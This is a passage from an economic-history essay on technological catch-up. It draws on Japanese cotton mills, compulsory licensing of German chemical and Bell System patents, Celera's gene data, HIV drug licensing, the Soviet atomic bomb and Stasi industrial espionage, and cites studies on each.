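A country's exports can grow quickly without bringing it closer to the leader. Cotton offers better evidence of catch-up because mills around the world used very similar machines. *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark, 1987) compares these mills in about 1910. The figures below are percentages of the English level, calculated from Clark's data.

| | Japan | China |
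|---|---|---|
| Yarn per spindle per hour | 96% | 79% |
| Cloth per loom per hour | 98% | 66% |
| Machines tended by each worker | 26% | 24% |

Japan had almost no modern mills in 1870, and forty years later its output per machine was nearly as high as England's. Juhász and colleagues cite this as a sign of how suddenly Japanese industry changed. But Japanese mills needed about four times as many workers per machine as English mills, hardly fewer than Chinese mills did, so Japan's output per worker was still far below England's.

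Clark himself did not think that access to technology explained the differences between countries, because mills in poor countries bought new British machinery and many hired British managers to run it. He also ruled out experience and the quality of the cotton. He concluded that the differences came from how efficiently people worked, which he attributed to local culture. That conclusion rests mostly on eliminating the alternatives.

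His later figures cast doubt on the view that mills needed technical books in the local language. In the 1920s, output per spindle was 15% above the British level in Japan and 17% above it in China. Yet even in 1950, only about 1,000 technical books existed in Chinese, compared with 70,000 in Japanese. At least a third of the Chinese industry had been under British management in 1915, so it may have brought in people who already had the knowledge in those books.

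### Books or engineers

Japan's first cotton mill, which opened in 1867, began with an English book on spinning owned by the lord of Satsuma, in the far south. He showed it to his adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu, who read Dutch but not English, so Ishikawa sent it to Nagasaki, where translating it into Dutch took a year. Juhász and colleagues tell the story to show how much of an obstacle language barriers were.

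What Ishikawa did next is less encouraging. Braguinsky (2015), in *Knowledge Diffusion and Industry Growth*, traced the technical advice behind most of Japan's early spinning firms (73 of 93) to individual engineers. Ishikawa, who had no training in engineering, became the government's chief adviser on spinning. Between 1883 and 1886, the state-supported mills that he or his associates guided produced about 25% less per spindle and 10% less per worker than the state-supported mills they did not guide. Ishikawa favoured water power, which often ran short for part of the year, and he recommended British machines designed for longer cotton fibres than Japan's. (There were fewer than twenty of these mills, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction.)

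The breakthrough came from the Osaka Spinning Company, a private firm that opened in 1883. Its founder, Shibusawa Eiichi, persuaded Yamanobe Takeo, a young Japanese economics student in London, to switch to engineering and then work alongside the spinners in a Lancashire mill. Yamanobe chose steam power, had the machine maker Platt Brothers adapt its equipment to Japanese cotton, and brought over one of its engineers to install it. By 1886 the company was making over 46% of the industry's yarn, and the government withdrew its support from the other mills.

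Some later improvements were easy to copy. In 1887 three Japanese engineers training in England decided to order a newer type of spinning machine, the ring frame, and almost every new mill then did the same. Learning to use imported cotton and blend different kinds took more skill. In 1893 the share of Indian and American cotton was more than twice as high in mills advised by college-educated engineers as in other mills. Methods did not become much the same everywhere until the late 1890s. Braguinsky and Hounshell (2015), in *Spinning Tales about Japanese Cotton Spinning*, think that earlier accounts overstated how easily the best technology spread, and that competition between mills was important.

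Most of these engineers had studied at the Imperial College of Engineering in Tokyo, which taught in English from British manuals. The Osaka company and other large mills also ran schools for their male workers, where the textbooks were mainly translations of Platt Brothers' catalogues and instructions. It seems likely that the engineers did not depend on translations to make the crucial choice of machines, but that translations helped them teach other workers.

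### The other explanations

Foreign experts are a serious alternative to books as an explanation for Japan's catch-up. The government hired 2,400 of them, who worked a combined 9,506 years, because officials understood that a machine was of little use without an instructor, whom one official called a "live machine". Hiring had peaked by 1875, well before exports changed, but a teacher's influence takes time to show. The college opened in 1871, and some of its graduates were choosing machines for the cotton industry in 1887.

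The effect of schooling is harder to separate from that of translation. Elementary school enrolment rose from 40% of boys in 1874 to 91% in 1890, and from 15% to 72% of girls. Juhász and colleagues argue that literacy spread too gradually to explain a sudden change. They may be right, but these children began to reach the mills in the 1880s, at the same time as the books. If educated workers were most useful in mechanised industries, schooling would produce the same pattern across industries as the books. The books were also of little use without people who could read them, so schooling and translation probably worked together, as the idea of absorptive capacity suggests.

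Opening to trade explains the pattern less well. Japan had been trading freely for 25 years before its manufactured exports began to grow rapidly, and in the study's first years its exports were shifting away from the industries with the most to learn from Britain. Railways and modern banks surely helped, but many other poor regions had them too without industrialising as Japan did, and earlier research on Japan's banks and railways found no large effects. Juhász and colleagues also controlled for how much steam power each industry used, and the result for Japan barely changed.

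The evidence is probably strong enough to rule out that Japan simply grew at its own steady pace until its exports changed. It is weaker at separating the effect of translation from that of Japan's other efforts to learn from the West. Dictionaries, schools, foreign teachers and study abroad were all part of one policy, and the mechanised industries could have benefited from all of them.

### Necessary but not sufficient

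Juhász and colleagues conclude that easy access to technical knowledge, usually through books in a language people could read, was necessary for industrialising in this period. They base this on the regions that lacked such books and did not shift towards the industries that could gain most from this knowledge. In British India, English had been the language of higher education since 1835, and neither law nor secrecy kept British manuals from Indian readers. But the 1891 census found only 386,032 Indians who could read English, 0.14% of the population. If 40% of Japanese people were literate, about 16 million could have read a manual in Japanese.

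Still, "necessary" may be too strong, because the evidence is a pattern of averages in which one country moved from one group to the other. The Chinese spinning mills of the 1920s suggest that foreign managers could sometimes replace books, at least within a factory.

China under Mao is evidence that technical books were not enough. After 1949 the government copied much of the Japanese approach, drawing on the Soviet Union as Japan had drawn on Britain, and the number of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to over 30,000 by the early 1960s. But income per person in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950, and growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, whose economic policies kept people from making good use of the books.

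### An old technology and a slow frontier

Britain's patents and manuals had been available for decades by the 1880s, when Japan became better able to use them. In terms of the simple model, Japan raised its own rate of learning, f, by spending money on it, without any new disclosure by Britain, the leader. The case therefore provides little evidence about what would have happened if Britain had published more or less.

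Japan was also learning old technology. The patents in the main test date from 1780 to 1852, and Juhász and colleagues chose them because countries in this period adopted inventions an average of 45 years after they appeared. The machinery was changing slowly. According to Clark, spinning machines in the 1920s were essentially the same as in 1910, so a manual could still be useful after taking years to translate. Japan was more like a developer starting late on handwritten-digit recognition, where the leader has little room left to improve, than a firm chasing a leader that improves every few months.

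Japan remained behind in fields that were still advancing. Parts of American industry had routinely made machines from interchangeable parts since the first half of the nineteenth century, but Japanese industry still could not do so in 1910 because its suppliers could not provide castings and steel of sufficient quality and precision. Technicians who had learned their trade in cotton spinning helped develop Toyoda's power loom of 1909.

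## Dyes, transistors and genes opened to rivals

The effect of openness is easiest to see when an outside event opens part of a leader's knowledge and leaves the rest closed. Economists call this a natural experiment, because they can compare the two parts. They have studied three in detail: German chemical patents after the First World War, the American telephone monopoly's patents in 1956, and human gene sequences around 2001.

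Anyone can read a patent, but using the invention requires the owner's permission. In 1918 and 1956, followers therefore gained permission to use inventions they could already read about, while the gene case also involved access to the information itself.

### German chemical patents

Before the war, German firms dominated synthetic organic chemistry, which produces complex carbon compounds such as dyes and drugs. They received 70% of American patents on these compounds between 1900 and 1910. American firms relied largely on natural, wood-based products.

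In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American firms use enemy-owned patents if this helped the war effort. A week before the armistice of November 1918, it amended the law to confiscate all these patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed them to American firms at low rates, mostly between 1919 and 1922. Several firms could license the same patent.

In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) compared 7,248 narrow fields of chemistry, 336 of which had at least one licensed patent. Tariffs and better scientific training should have helped American chemists in every field, so they do not easily explain why some fields did better than others.

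After 1918, American inventors received about 0.15 more patents a year in a licensed field than the trend in the other fields would predict. The average field had 0.62, so this is an increase of nearly 25%, which Moser and Voena round down to about 20% in their conclusions. The size depends on how one counts. The Patent Office lists many patents under several fields, and when Moser and Voena counted only the main one, the increase was 8% and no longer statistically significant. (The effect of each additional licence remained significant.)

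Higher demand for American chemicals in the Germans' absence seems unlikely to explain the American gains alone, because other foreigners should then have benefited too. French inventors, who also lagged in organic chemistry but could not use the American licences, did not invent more in the licensed fields. American inventors also gained relative to all other non-German inventors.

The effect first became statistically clear in patents from 1927 and was strongest in the 1930s. Since the Patent Office took about three years to grant a patent, the main rise in applications began around 1928 or 1929, six to nine years after most of the licences.

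The new licensees had a lot to learn. Du Pont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green. The company needed several years to master the dye, even though a British firm that owned a confiscated German plant shared its methods under an agreement. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's American machinery as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

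The patents also left out details. BASF's patents on the Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but not the catalysts. American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process. During a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a German patent and failed.

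Du Pont's patenting rose about four times as much in fields where it held a licence as in fields where other American firms held one. Du Pont chose its licences, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of holding one, but it fits the view that a firm acquires tacit knowledge mainly by making the product.

### The German firms' response

*Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) found that compulsory licensing was associated with a 30% increase in invention by the German firms whose patents the Americans had licensed.

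An earlier draft, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, compares 101 fields of German chemistry that contained a licensed patent with 111 that did not. German inventors' patent applications in Germany rose about 28% more in the licensed fields. Some of these patents may have been worth little, because a firm that has lost patents may file many minor ones to fend off competitors. But renewing a German patent was expensive, so firms tended to keep only those they valued. Patents renewed for at least five years still rose by 17%.

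Baten and colleagues think competition was responsible. More inventors became active in the licensed fields, and patenting increased most where there had been little competition before. But in azo dyes, the field with by far the most licensed patents, patents by German inventors fell from about 29 a year to 24, probably because wartime demand had left the industry with too many factories. The licences covered only American patents, so German firms could still profit from their inventions in Germany and other countries.

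Invention therefore rose on both sides, which in the simple model can leave the time lag unchanged. The table uses Moser and Voena's data on American patents in the licensed fields, which give some idea of whether the Americans gained ground. The third column is a new calculation from Moser and Voena's rounded shares, so it is approximate.

| Year | German inventors | Everyone else | German share |
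|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 103 | 50 | 67% |
| 1925 | 58 | 125 | 32% |
| 1930 | 103 | 175 | 37% |

The German share of patents in these fields fell by almost half between 1911 and 1930, but the war had already caused the fall. In 1919 the share was only 2%. Between 1925 and 1930, when the effect of the licences first appeared, it was rising again, and perhaps it would have recovered further without them. "Everyone else" also includes British, French and Swiss inventors.

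Patent counts don't measure the quality of the dyes. Moser and Voena's one other sign that the Americans were approaching the frontier is that scientists cited American chemistry more in the 1930s. By then the United States was also gaining some scientists whom the Nazis had dismissed from German universities. They arrived too late to explain why American patenting began to rise, but they may have contributed to later gains.

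### Bell's patents

In the 1950s the Bell System, owned by American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), ran 98% of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones. Its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made over 90% of the country's telephone equipment. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor, the small electronic switch and amplifier that later made modern computers possible.

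The government sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a break-up, and in January 1956 the two sides agreed to a much milder settlement, a consent decree. Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. More than half were mainly useful outside telephony, because Bell Labs did so much basic science and war work.

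Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The figures that follow come from their 2017 working paper.

An inventor who builds on a patented idea has to cite the patent, even if it is free to use. Watzinger and colleagues therefore counted how often later patents cited Bell's. They compared each Bell patent with patents from the same year and technical class that other inventors had cited equally often before 1949. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than they would have without the decree.

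The effect on each patent was modest. A Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, compared with the 0.115 or so it would have received without the decree. That is one extra citation a year for every fifty patents, or nearly 1,000 in all if the effect was the same for every patent the decree covered.

The increase started a year before the decree because people expected it. Bell had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954. In 1955 it began to delay its pending patent applications at the Patent Office, since patents issued after the decree could still earn royalties.

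Young inventors and companies with few patents gained most. Their citations of Bell patents rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else, and they accounted for about 70% of the total increase. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the sale price and offered lower rates to companies that licensed their own patents in return, but new companies had little to trade. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had an exchange agreement with Bell, so the decree excluded them from the free licences, and their citations of Bell patents did not rise.

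Citations from people with no connection to Bell rose, while those from former Bell inventors and their collaborators fell. Watzinger and colleagues think these insiders already had good access to Bell's technology. The rise therefore probably didn't come from ideas taken by the several well-known researchers who left Bell at about this time.

The Bell licences had an effect almost at once, whereas the chemical licences took most of a decade. This is probably because American electronics companies already had much of the skill they needed and lacked mainly the right to use it, while Winthrop had the right and even the machines but not the skill.

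A second test in the working paper is less convincing. Fields that contained a free Bell patent gained about 25% more patents than similar fields in the first five years, and the difference kept growing after the Bell patents expired. But the difference began to widen in 1953, before Bell had offered to license anything for free, so something else must have started it, possibly Bell's licensing of the transistor in 1952.

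### Why telephone equipment did not change

The government had brought the case to open up the market for telephone equipment, but almost none of the extra citations came from that market. The increase was smaller in technologies closer to telephone equipment.

A rival could now use Bell's patents but still had nobody to sell to. Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that it was "rather a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent" without a market. Competitors got proper access only after the government sued again in 1974 and broke up the Bell System in 1983.

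In other industries, Bell supplied technology but did not sell the final product, and the decree banned it from starting. New companies there could build on Bell's inventions without competing with Bell. The decree therefore helped inventors more in those industries than in Bell's own market, where catching up would have meant taking its customers.

### Teaching people to make transistors

Bell had already gone further with the transistor. In 1952, while the first lawsuit was still running, AT&T began to license its transistor patents and teach the licensees how to use them. That April, engineers from about forty companies spent more than a week learning how to manufacture transistors and visited Western Electric's transistor factory. Each company had paid a $25,000 advance on its royalties. Bell turned the lectures into a manual that engineers nicknamed "Mother Bell's Cookbook".

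Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that use of the transistor spread much faster after 1952, including into other technologies. They conclude that the patents and the teaching were both important. A later cut in royalties brought no further increase, so the price of a licence seems to have mattered less than having one and knowing how to use it.

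In transistors, followers overtook the leader. Texas Instruments, one of the early licensees, sold the first commercial silicon transistors in 1954. Engineers at Texas Instruments and at Fairchild, a young Californian company, then invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. Gordon Moore, who helped found Fairchild and later Intel, believed that the antitrust suit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry to start.

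Moore also credited the people who left Bell. Gordon Teal joined Texas Instruments in 1953 and led its work on silicon, and William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, started the company from which Fairchild's founders came. The new firms had licences, lessons and some of Bell's best people, and after 1956 the law kept Bell, the leader, out of their markets. It is hard to know how far they would have got with the patents alone.

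### Who owned the genes

In the late 1990s two groups raced to read the human genome, the complete sequence of human DNA. The public Human Genome Project posted its sequences online within about a day of producing them, for anyone to use. Celera, an American company, sold access to its own. Celera published its draft in 2001. Academic scientists could then look up the sequences for free but could not pass them on, and companies needed a licence to use them commercially. The public project later sequenced the same genes, so Celera's control over any gene ended by 2003.

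In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with genes that were already public. She counted the publications linking each gene to a trait or disease and checked whether a diagnostic test for it existed. Celera's control reduced this later research and product development by around 20 to 30%. The difference persisted after the genes became public, even though Celera had held them for two years at most.

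The public project may have started with the genes that looked most useful, leaving the less promising ones to Celera. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public.

Gene patents seem to have done much less harm. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) found that these patents had no important effect, on average, on later research or commercial development. Patented genes already looked more valuable than unpatented ones before anyone patented them, which would bias a simple comparison. Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used differences in how strict patent examiners are, which make an application's success partly a matter of luck.

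The two results may differ because a patent application publishes the sequence, while Celera's contracts restricted the data itself. A university scientist who reads a gene patent can often carry on with her research, and the owner has little reason to sue her, but she cannot study a sequence she does not have. If this is right, access to the information mattered more for gene research than formal permission to use it.

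Bell's patents were just as public, yet removing the need for permission did increase invention. The difference may be that many of Bell's followers were companies that wanted to sell products and so could not safely ignore a patent. Watzinger and colleagues cite other economists who found that citations to a patent rose 50% after American courts struck it down, with most of the rise coming from small companies building on the patents of large ones. Firms tend to go to court over the patents that matter most, so that figure is probably too high for an ordinary patent.

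### Measuring invention and measuring the gap

All these studies measure *follow-on invention*, meaning new work that builds on earlier work. It can grow without any follower getting closer to the leader. An extra citation of a Bell patent might come from a company that was making better car parts and never tried to match Bell. The Celera case hardly involved followers, because the scientists who used the gene sequences wanted to understand diseases rather than outdo Celera at sequencing.

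The studies also compare open fields with closed ones, so they do not show what happened to the leader's overall position. If American chemists moved from a closed field to an open one, the difference between the two fields would grow more than total American invention did. Moser and Voena point out that the comparison could also understate the effect of opening a field, since what chemists learned in a licensed field could help them in neighbouring ones.

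To show catch-up, a study would need to measure the same capability on both sides over time, such as the range of dyes each country could make, their cost, or the year an American firm first matched each German product. Moser and Voena give one early figure of this kind, reporting that in late 1919 American companies could make only about a hundred more dyes than before the war.

### Whether forced licensing discourages the leader

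Companies that own valuable patents usually object that forced licensing weakens the incentive to invent. This is the same problem Arrow described, except that here the state makes the information free.

If the objection is correct, forced licensing could produce more catch-up. Suppose the leader in the simple model slows from 1 unit a year to 0.8 and nothing else changes. The time lag falls from 6 months to 4.5. A government that cared only about the gap would count this as a success, even though the follower also ends up improving by only 0.8 a year because it has less to copy.

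Neither the German firms nor Bell slowed down much. After the decree, Bell built on its own patents slightly less, but other companies built on them more, and their increase was larger than Bell's decrease. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, but its research moved towards telecommunications, the only business Bell still had.

Bell was unusual, though, because its regulators let it earn a set return on its investments, so it had little reason to cut research. It could also still charge for patents issued after the decree. The German firms had lost their American patents because of a war, and they had no reason to expect another one soon. In both cases the government mostly took the results of past research rather than future research.

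Drug companies faced a more lasting threat. In 1997 South Africa passed a law that would let it obtain cheap versions of patented HIV drugs. Brazil threatened compulsory licences the next year, and over a dozen countries later issued them. *The Impact of Weakened Patent Rights on Innovation* (Baik, Lemus and Marshall, 2025) examines how this affected the number of HIV drugs in development. It compares HIV with a weighted mix of other diseases, with the weights chosen so that the mix matched HIV as closely as possible before July 1997.

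Over the next nine years, an average of 138 fewer HIV drugs were in development than the comparison predicted, a shortfall equal to about 47% of the number in development when South Africa passed its law. For drugs in the later stages of human trials, the shortfall was 42, or 61%. When Baik and colleagues repeated the analysis for other diseases, which had faced no such threat, they rarely got a result as large.

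The main difficulty is that HIV treatment changed completely at almost the same time. From the mid-1990s, drug combinations made the infection manageable, which made a new drug less valuable. Baik and colleagues reply that the number of HIV drugs kept growing for some time after the combinations appeared, then dropped abruptly in 1997. They also argue that better treatment should have discouraged early projects most, but late-stage trials fell sharply too.

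Their reply is reasonable but not conclusive. Drug development takes about ten years, so an abrupt fall in research is surprising, especially as the companies were still fighting the South African law in 1998 and their largest price cuts came after 2001. Most revenue from HIV drugs came from rich countries, which were not overriding patents. The companies may have feared that the policy or the low prices would spread, but a threat confined to poorer countries seems too small to cut research by almost half.

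Other evidence on drugs is mixed. The legal scholar Colleen Chien studied six earlier episodes of compulsory licensing and concluded that it had not reduced the incentive to innovate, but Scherer and Watal argued the opposite. Baik and colleagues, who cite both studies, also cite work showing that stronger patents under the world trade rules of 1995 increased drug research in wealthy countries but not research on the diseases of poor ones. That could mean that revenue from poor countries matters little to drug companies, or that the companies expected those countries to override the patents.

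The objection is probably strongest where inventing is expensive, copying is cheap and the leader expects the government to step in again. An AI developer deciding whether to pay for its next model also has to consider what it will earn from leading. A government that opens old patents once, without warning, puts much less of the leader's future research at risk, and the German and American cases are both close to that.

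## The Soviet atomic bomb and East German industrial spying

Governments have also tried to keep technology from foreign rivals. In 1719 Britain made it illegal for craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries, and later in the century it banned exports of textile machinery and other tools. Reliable textbooks hardly existed, so the best way to steal an invention was to bribe a skilled workman, according to a history published by Grove Atlantic. John Holker, a Jacobite born near Manchester, spent decades doing this for the French government, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Some workers lied under oath to get out. Samuel Mearbeck, who arrived in Boston with his cutlery tools, told the customs officers that the blame for a false oath lay with whoever demanded it, and they laughed. Using official records, Jeremy (1977) found in *Damming the Flood* that the policy became more contradictory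 and harder to enforce over time. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and machinery from 1843. The bans may have slowed some followers, but they could not keep people with the tacit knowledge from leaving.

### Four years instead of eight

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, a time lag of four years and six weeks. (The level gap was still large. The United States had over a hundred bombs by then, and the Soviet Union had just exploded its only one.)

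American analysts had expected a longer lead. William Burr writes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that for several years they considered a Soviet bomb possible by mid-1950 but unlikely before mid-1953. Houghton describes a consensus among scientists, soldiers and politicians that 1953 was the earliest probable date. A few weeks after the test, the director of the CIA said he didn't think it had taken them by surprise. His claim is easier to defend if one counts the mid-1950 date.

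The Soviet government wanted to keep its own test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up. It did not know that the Americans could detect a nuclear explosion from a distance, and President Truman announced the test that September.

### What the spies supplied

The analysts did not know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, and 19-year-old Theodore Hall gave Moscow information on implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates. Historians had long known of three spies inside the project, and in 2019 they identified a fourth, the engineer Oscar Seborer (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). The first Soviet bomb closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

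The Soviet Union had scientists who could make use of all this. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a US Air Force Academy report based on Russian publications, traces the project's foundations to outstanding Soviet research in nuclear physics before the German invasion. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, wrote that spying had provided "very important guidelines for our research". According to *Soviet Nuclear Espionage in the USA during World War II*, his scientists analysed what the spies sent, and this analysis was closely tied to the spying itself. This is an unusually direct form of absorptive capacity, because the scientists who could understand the intelligence also helped choose what the spies looked for.

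Estimates of the time saved vary widely. David Holloway, who wrote a major history of the Soviet project, believes that stolen secrets cut months or even years off it, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account on a commercial website, says that historians think spying saved one to two years. A biography of Melita Norwood, who passed British nuclear secrets to Moscow, claims that she sped up the programme by five years. History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* calls the book controversial. Five years seems too long, because it implies that the Soviets would have built a bomb without her help in 1954, later than American analysts expected when they knew little about the spying. Holloway's estimate also deserves some caution, because Russia released much of its material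 after he had finished his book, as he told the Nuclear Museum.

If spying saved one to two years, the Soviet Union would otherwise have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. That is still two to three years before the American forecast of mid-1953, so at least half of the forecast's error must have had other causes. One was probably the widespread belief in 1945, described in a New York Review of Books article on Holloway's book, that the Soviets were scientifically and technologically backward.

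### A published account of the bomb

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a book about how it had made the bomb, written by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that civilian scientists wanted citizens to have the facts, while the army wanted to set limits on what people could say.

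General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, let Smyth describe which methods of making bomb material had worked and roughly how. Groves thought newspaper readers would soon work this out anyway, and he held back the technical details. Critics at the time thought the overall picture was more valuable than the details, because anyone who started with the right methods would discover the details along the way.

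The Soviets translated the report quickly and with great care. The army's first printing, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence about an unforeseen "poisoning" effect that had very nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, from working. Poisoning occurs when some fission products absorb neutrons and suppress the chain reaction. The army reconsidered, and the sentence was left out of the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Russian translation mainly followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence word for word.

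In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish took this as evidence that a Soviet expert had closely compared the two editions. He may have been right, but a reader of Wellerstein's blog later found the sentence in the 1945 British edition and a 1947 American government reprint too. Either way, the deletion did not keep the information from the Soviets.

An expert could also fill in much of what Smyth had left out. The novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, a prisoner in Stalin's camps, once had the report for two nights and later described it from memory to fellow prisoners in a Moscow cell. One of them, the biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, was an authority on the effects of radiation, but he had been in prison for a year and knew nothing about the bomb. He still supplied some of the parts that Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or not understood.

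It is hard to say how much time the report saved. Soviet scientists already had much more detailed information from Los Alamos, so the report was probably most useful to them as a check on what the spies had sent. A country without spies would have gained more from it.

### Knowing that a bomb worked

The United States could not use the bomb and also keep secret that it worked. This fact contains no instructions, but it is valuable information, because it removes much of the risk of spending a fortune on something impossible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs 100 and a working bomb is worth 200. A government that gives it a 40% chance of success expects a return of 80 and doesn't start. If a rival's success raises that chance to 80%, the expected return is 160 and the project goes ahead. In the simple model, such news mainly raises r, the follower's progress through its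 own research, because the follower now tries harder. (Publicity about the AI language model GPT-3 later gave other laboratories information of this kind.)

The Soviets had already learned from spying that others took the bomb seriously. Stalin is said to have known about the Manhattan Project long before Truman did. But the Soviet project became the country's top priority only after the Americans exploded their bombs. Stalin may have needed to know that his rivals had succeeded, not just that they were trying. Hiroshima also showed what a bomb could do to a city, and the end of the war freed people and money, so it is impossible to say how much of the change came from proof that a bomb was feasible.

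### Uranium and factories

The Soviets still had to make the plutonium. According to the Smyth Report, the Hanford reactors used up only a few grams of uranium a day for every tonne they contained, so they could make only a few grams of plutonium per tonne each day. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. At an illustrative rate of one gram per tonne a day, 100 tonnes of uranium would produce enough for one bomb in two months, but 10 tonnes would take over a year and a half. In practice, a graphite reactor running on natural uranium needs tens of tonnes of it to work. The Soviet Union had mined very little uranium by 1945, and some of its early supply came from stocks it found in defeated Germany.

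A plutonium reactor also needs large quantities of either heavy water or very pure graphite, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains. The CIA knew that the Soviets could produce heavy water on a large scale, but not that they had chosen graphite.

These material needs probably explain why the Soviets took longer than the Americans. The Americans began full-scale work in late 1942 and tested a bomb less than three years later, with no example to copy. The Soviets took four years from the time they made the bomb their top priority, despite having the design. American industry was larger and undamaged by the war, and the United States had the resources to try several ways of making bomb material at once.

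The lag was shorter for the hydrogen bomb. By then the Soviet Union had its own uranium, reactors and experienced teams. It tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the first American test. However, that device was much weaker than the American one and worked differently. The Soviets did not test a bomb of the American type until November 1955, a lag of three years.

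### The Stasi's informants

No one can observe how the Soviet project would have gone without spies, but East Germany's spying in the West left enough records for a statistical study. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses those records to estimate how much the stolen information helped East German industry. Unless otherwise noted, the details here come from the earlier working paper (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017).

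After the Second World War, Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc. East Germany increasingly relied on the Stasi, its secret police and intelligence service, to obtain what it could not buy. A state company could submit a wish list. In November 1986, for example, the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 informants delivered technology for it.

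The Stasi's database survived the fall of the regime by luck. It records 189,725 items of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, each with its date, source and keywords. The median informant supplied four items, but one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. About two-thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics.

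They measured the gap between the two Germanies in *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to the labour and equipment used to produce it. They then tested whether the gap shrank faster in sectors that had recently received more information. In their main estimate, each item received per million euros of East German output reduced the logarithm of the gap by 0.049 over the next three years. The typical variation between sectors and years (one standard deviation) was 1.4 items per million euros, so a sector that received that much more information narrowed its gap by about 7% more (1.4 × 0.049). The estimate allowed for patents, how far behind the sector was at the start, and permanent differences between sectors.

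The Stasi may have aimed its informants at sectors that were about to change for other reasons. Rapid progress in a West German industry would also give spies more to steal while widening the gap with East Germany, which would hide some of the benefit of spying. Glitz and Meyersson therefore ran one test using only the flow of information expected from informants already active in 1970. Another test used informants who stopped reporting, assuming that most had retired or changed jobs. Both tests gave larger effects than the main estimate.

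They also checked whether the stolen information predicted productivity in 18 other developed countries, which never received it. The average effect was −0.015, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with −0.038 for East Germany in the same test. This is reassuring, but the margin of error around the 18-country average is wide enough to include the East German figure.

### How much the gap shrank

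The table shows the ratio of West German to East German industrial productivity, calculated from the working paper's figures. The last column gives the paper's estimate of what the ratio would have been if East Germany had not spied and had done more of its own research instead.

| | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 sectors | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

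By this estimate, spying accounts for nearly all of the modest narrowing of the gap after 1972. In computers and electronics, where the Stasi concentrated its efforts, East Germany fell further behind even with the stolen information, but would have fallen much further behind without it.

In the published version, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as productivity about 15% higher with spying than without. Applied to the 1989 figure in the table, this means West Germany would have been about 3.3 times as productive as East Germany without spying, instead of 2.9 times. The estimated effect more than doubled between versions, which suggests that its size depends a good deal on the method.

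A small part of the information did most of the work. From 1980 the Stasi graded many items for quality and rated only 2.8% of those it graded "very valuable". Glitz and Meyersson found a large effect for these and none for the average item. (Items with low grades also seemed to help, which is odd and suggests that the grades were not very reliable.)

Spying was also most effective in the sectors where East Germany was already closest to the West. The estimated effect of an item there was about twelve times that in the sectors furthest behind, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Cohen and Levinthal's argument predicts this pattern, but the simple model, in which a wider gap means faster learning, does not.

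### Less research at home

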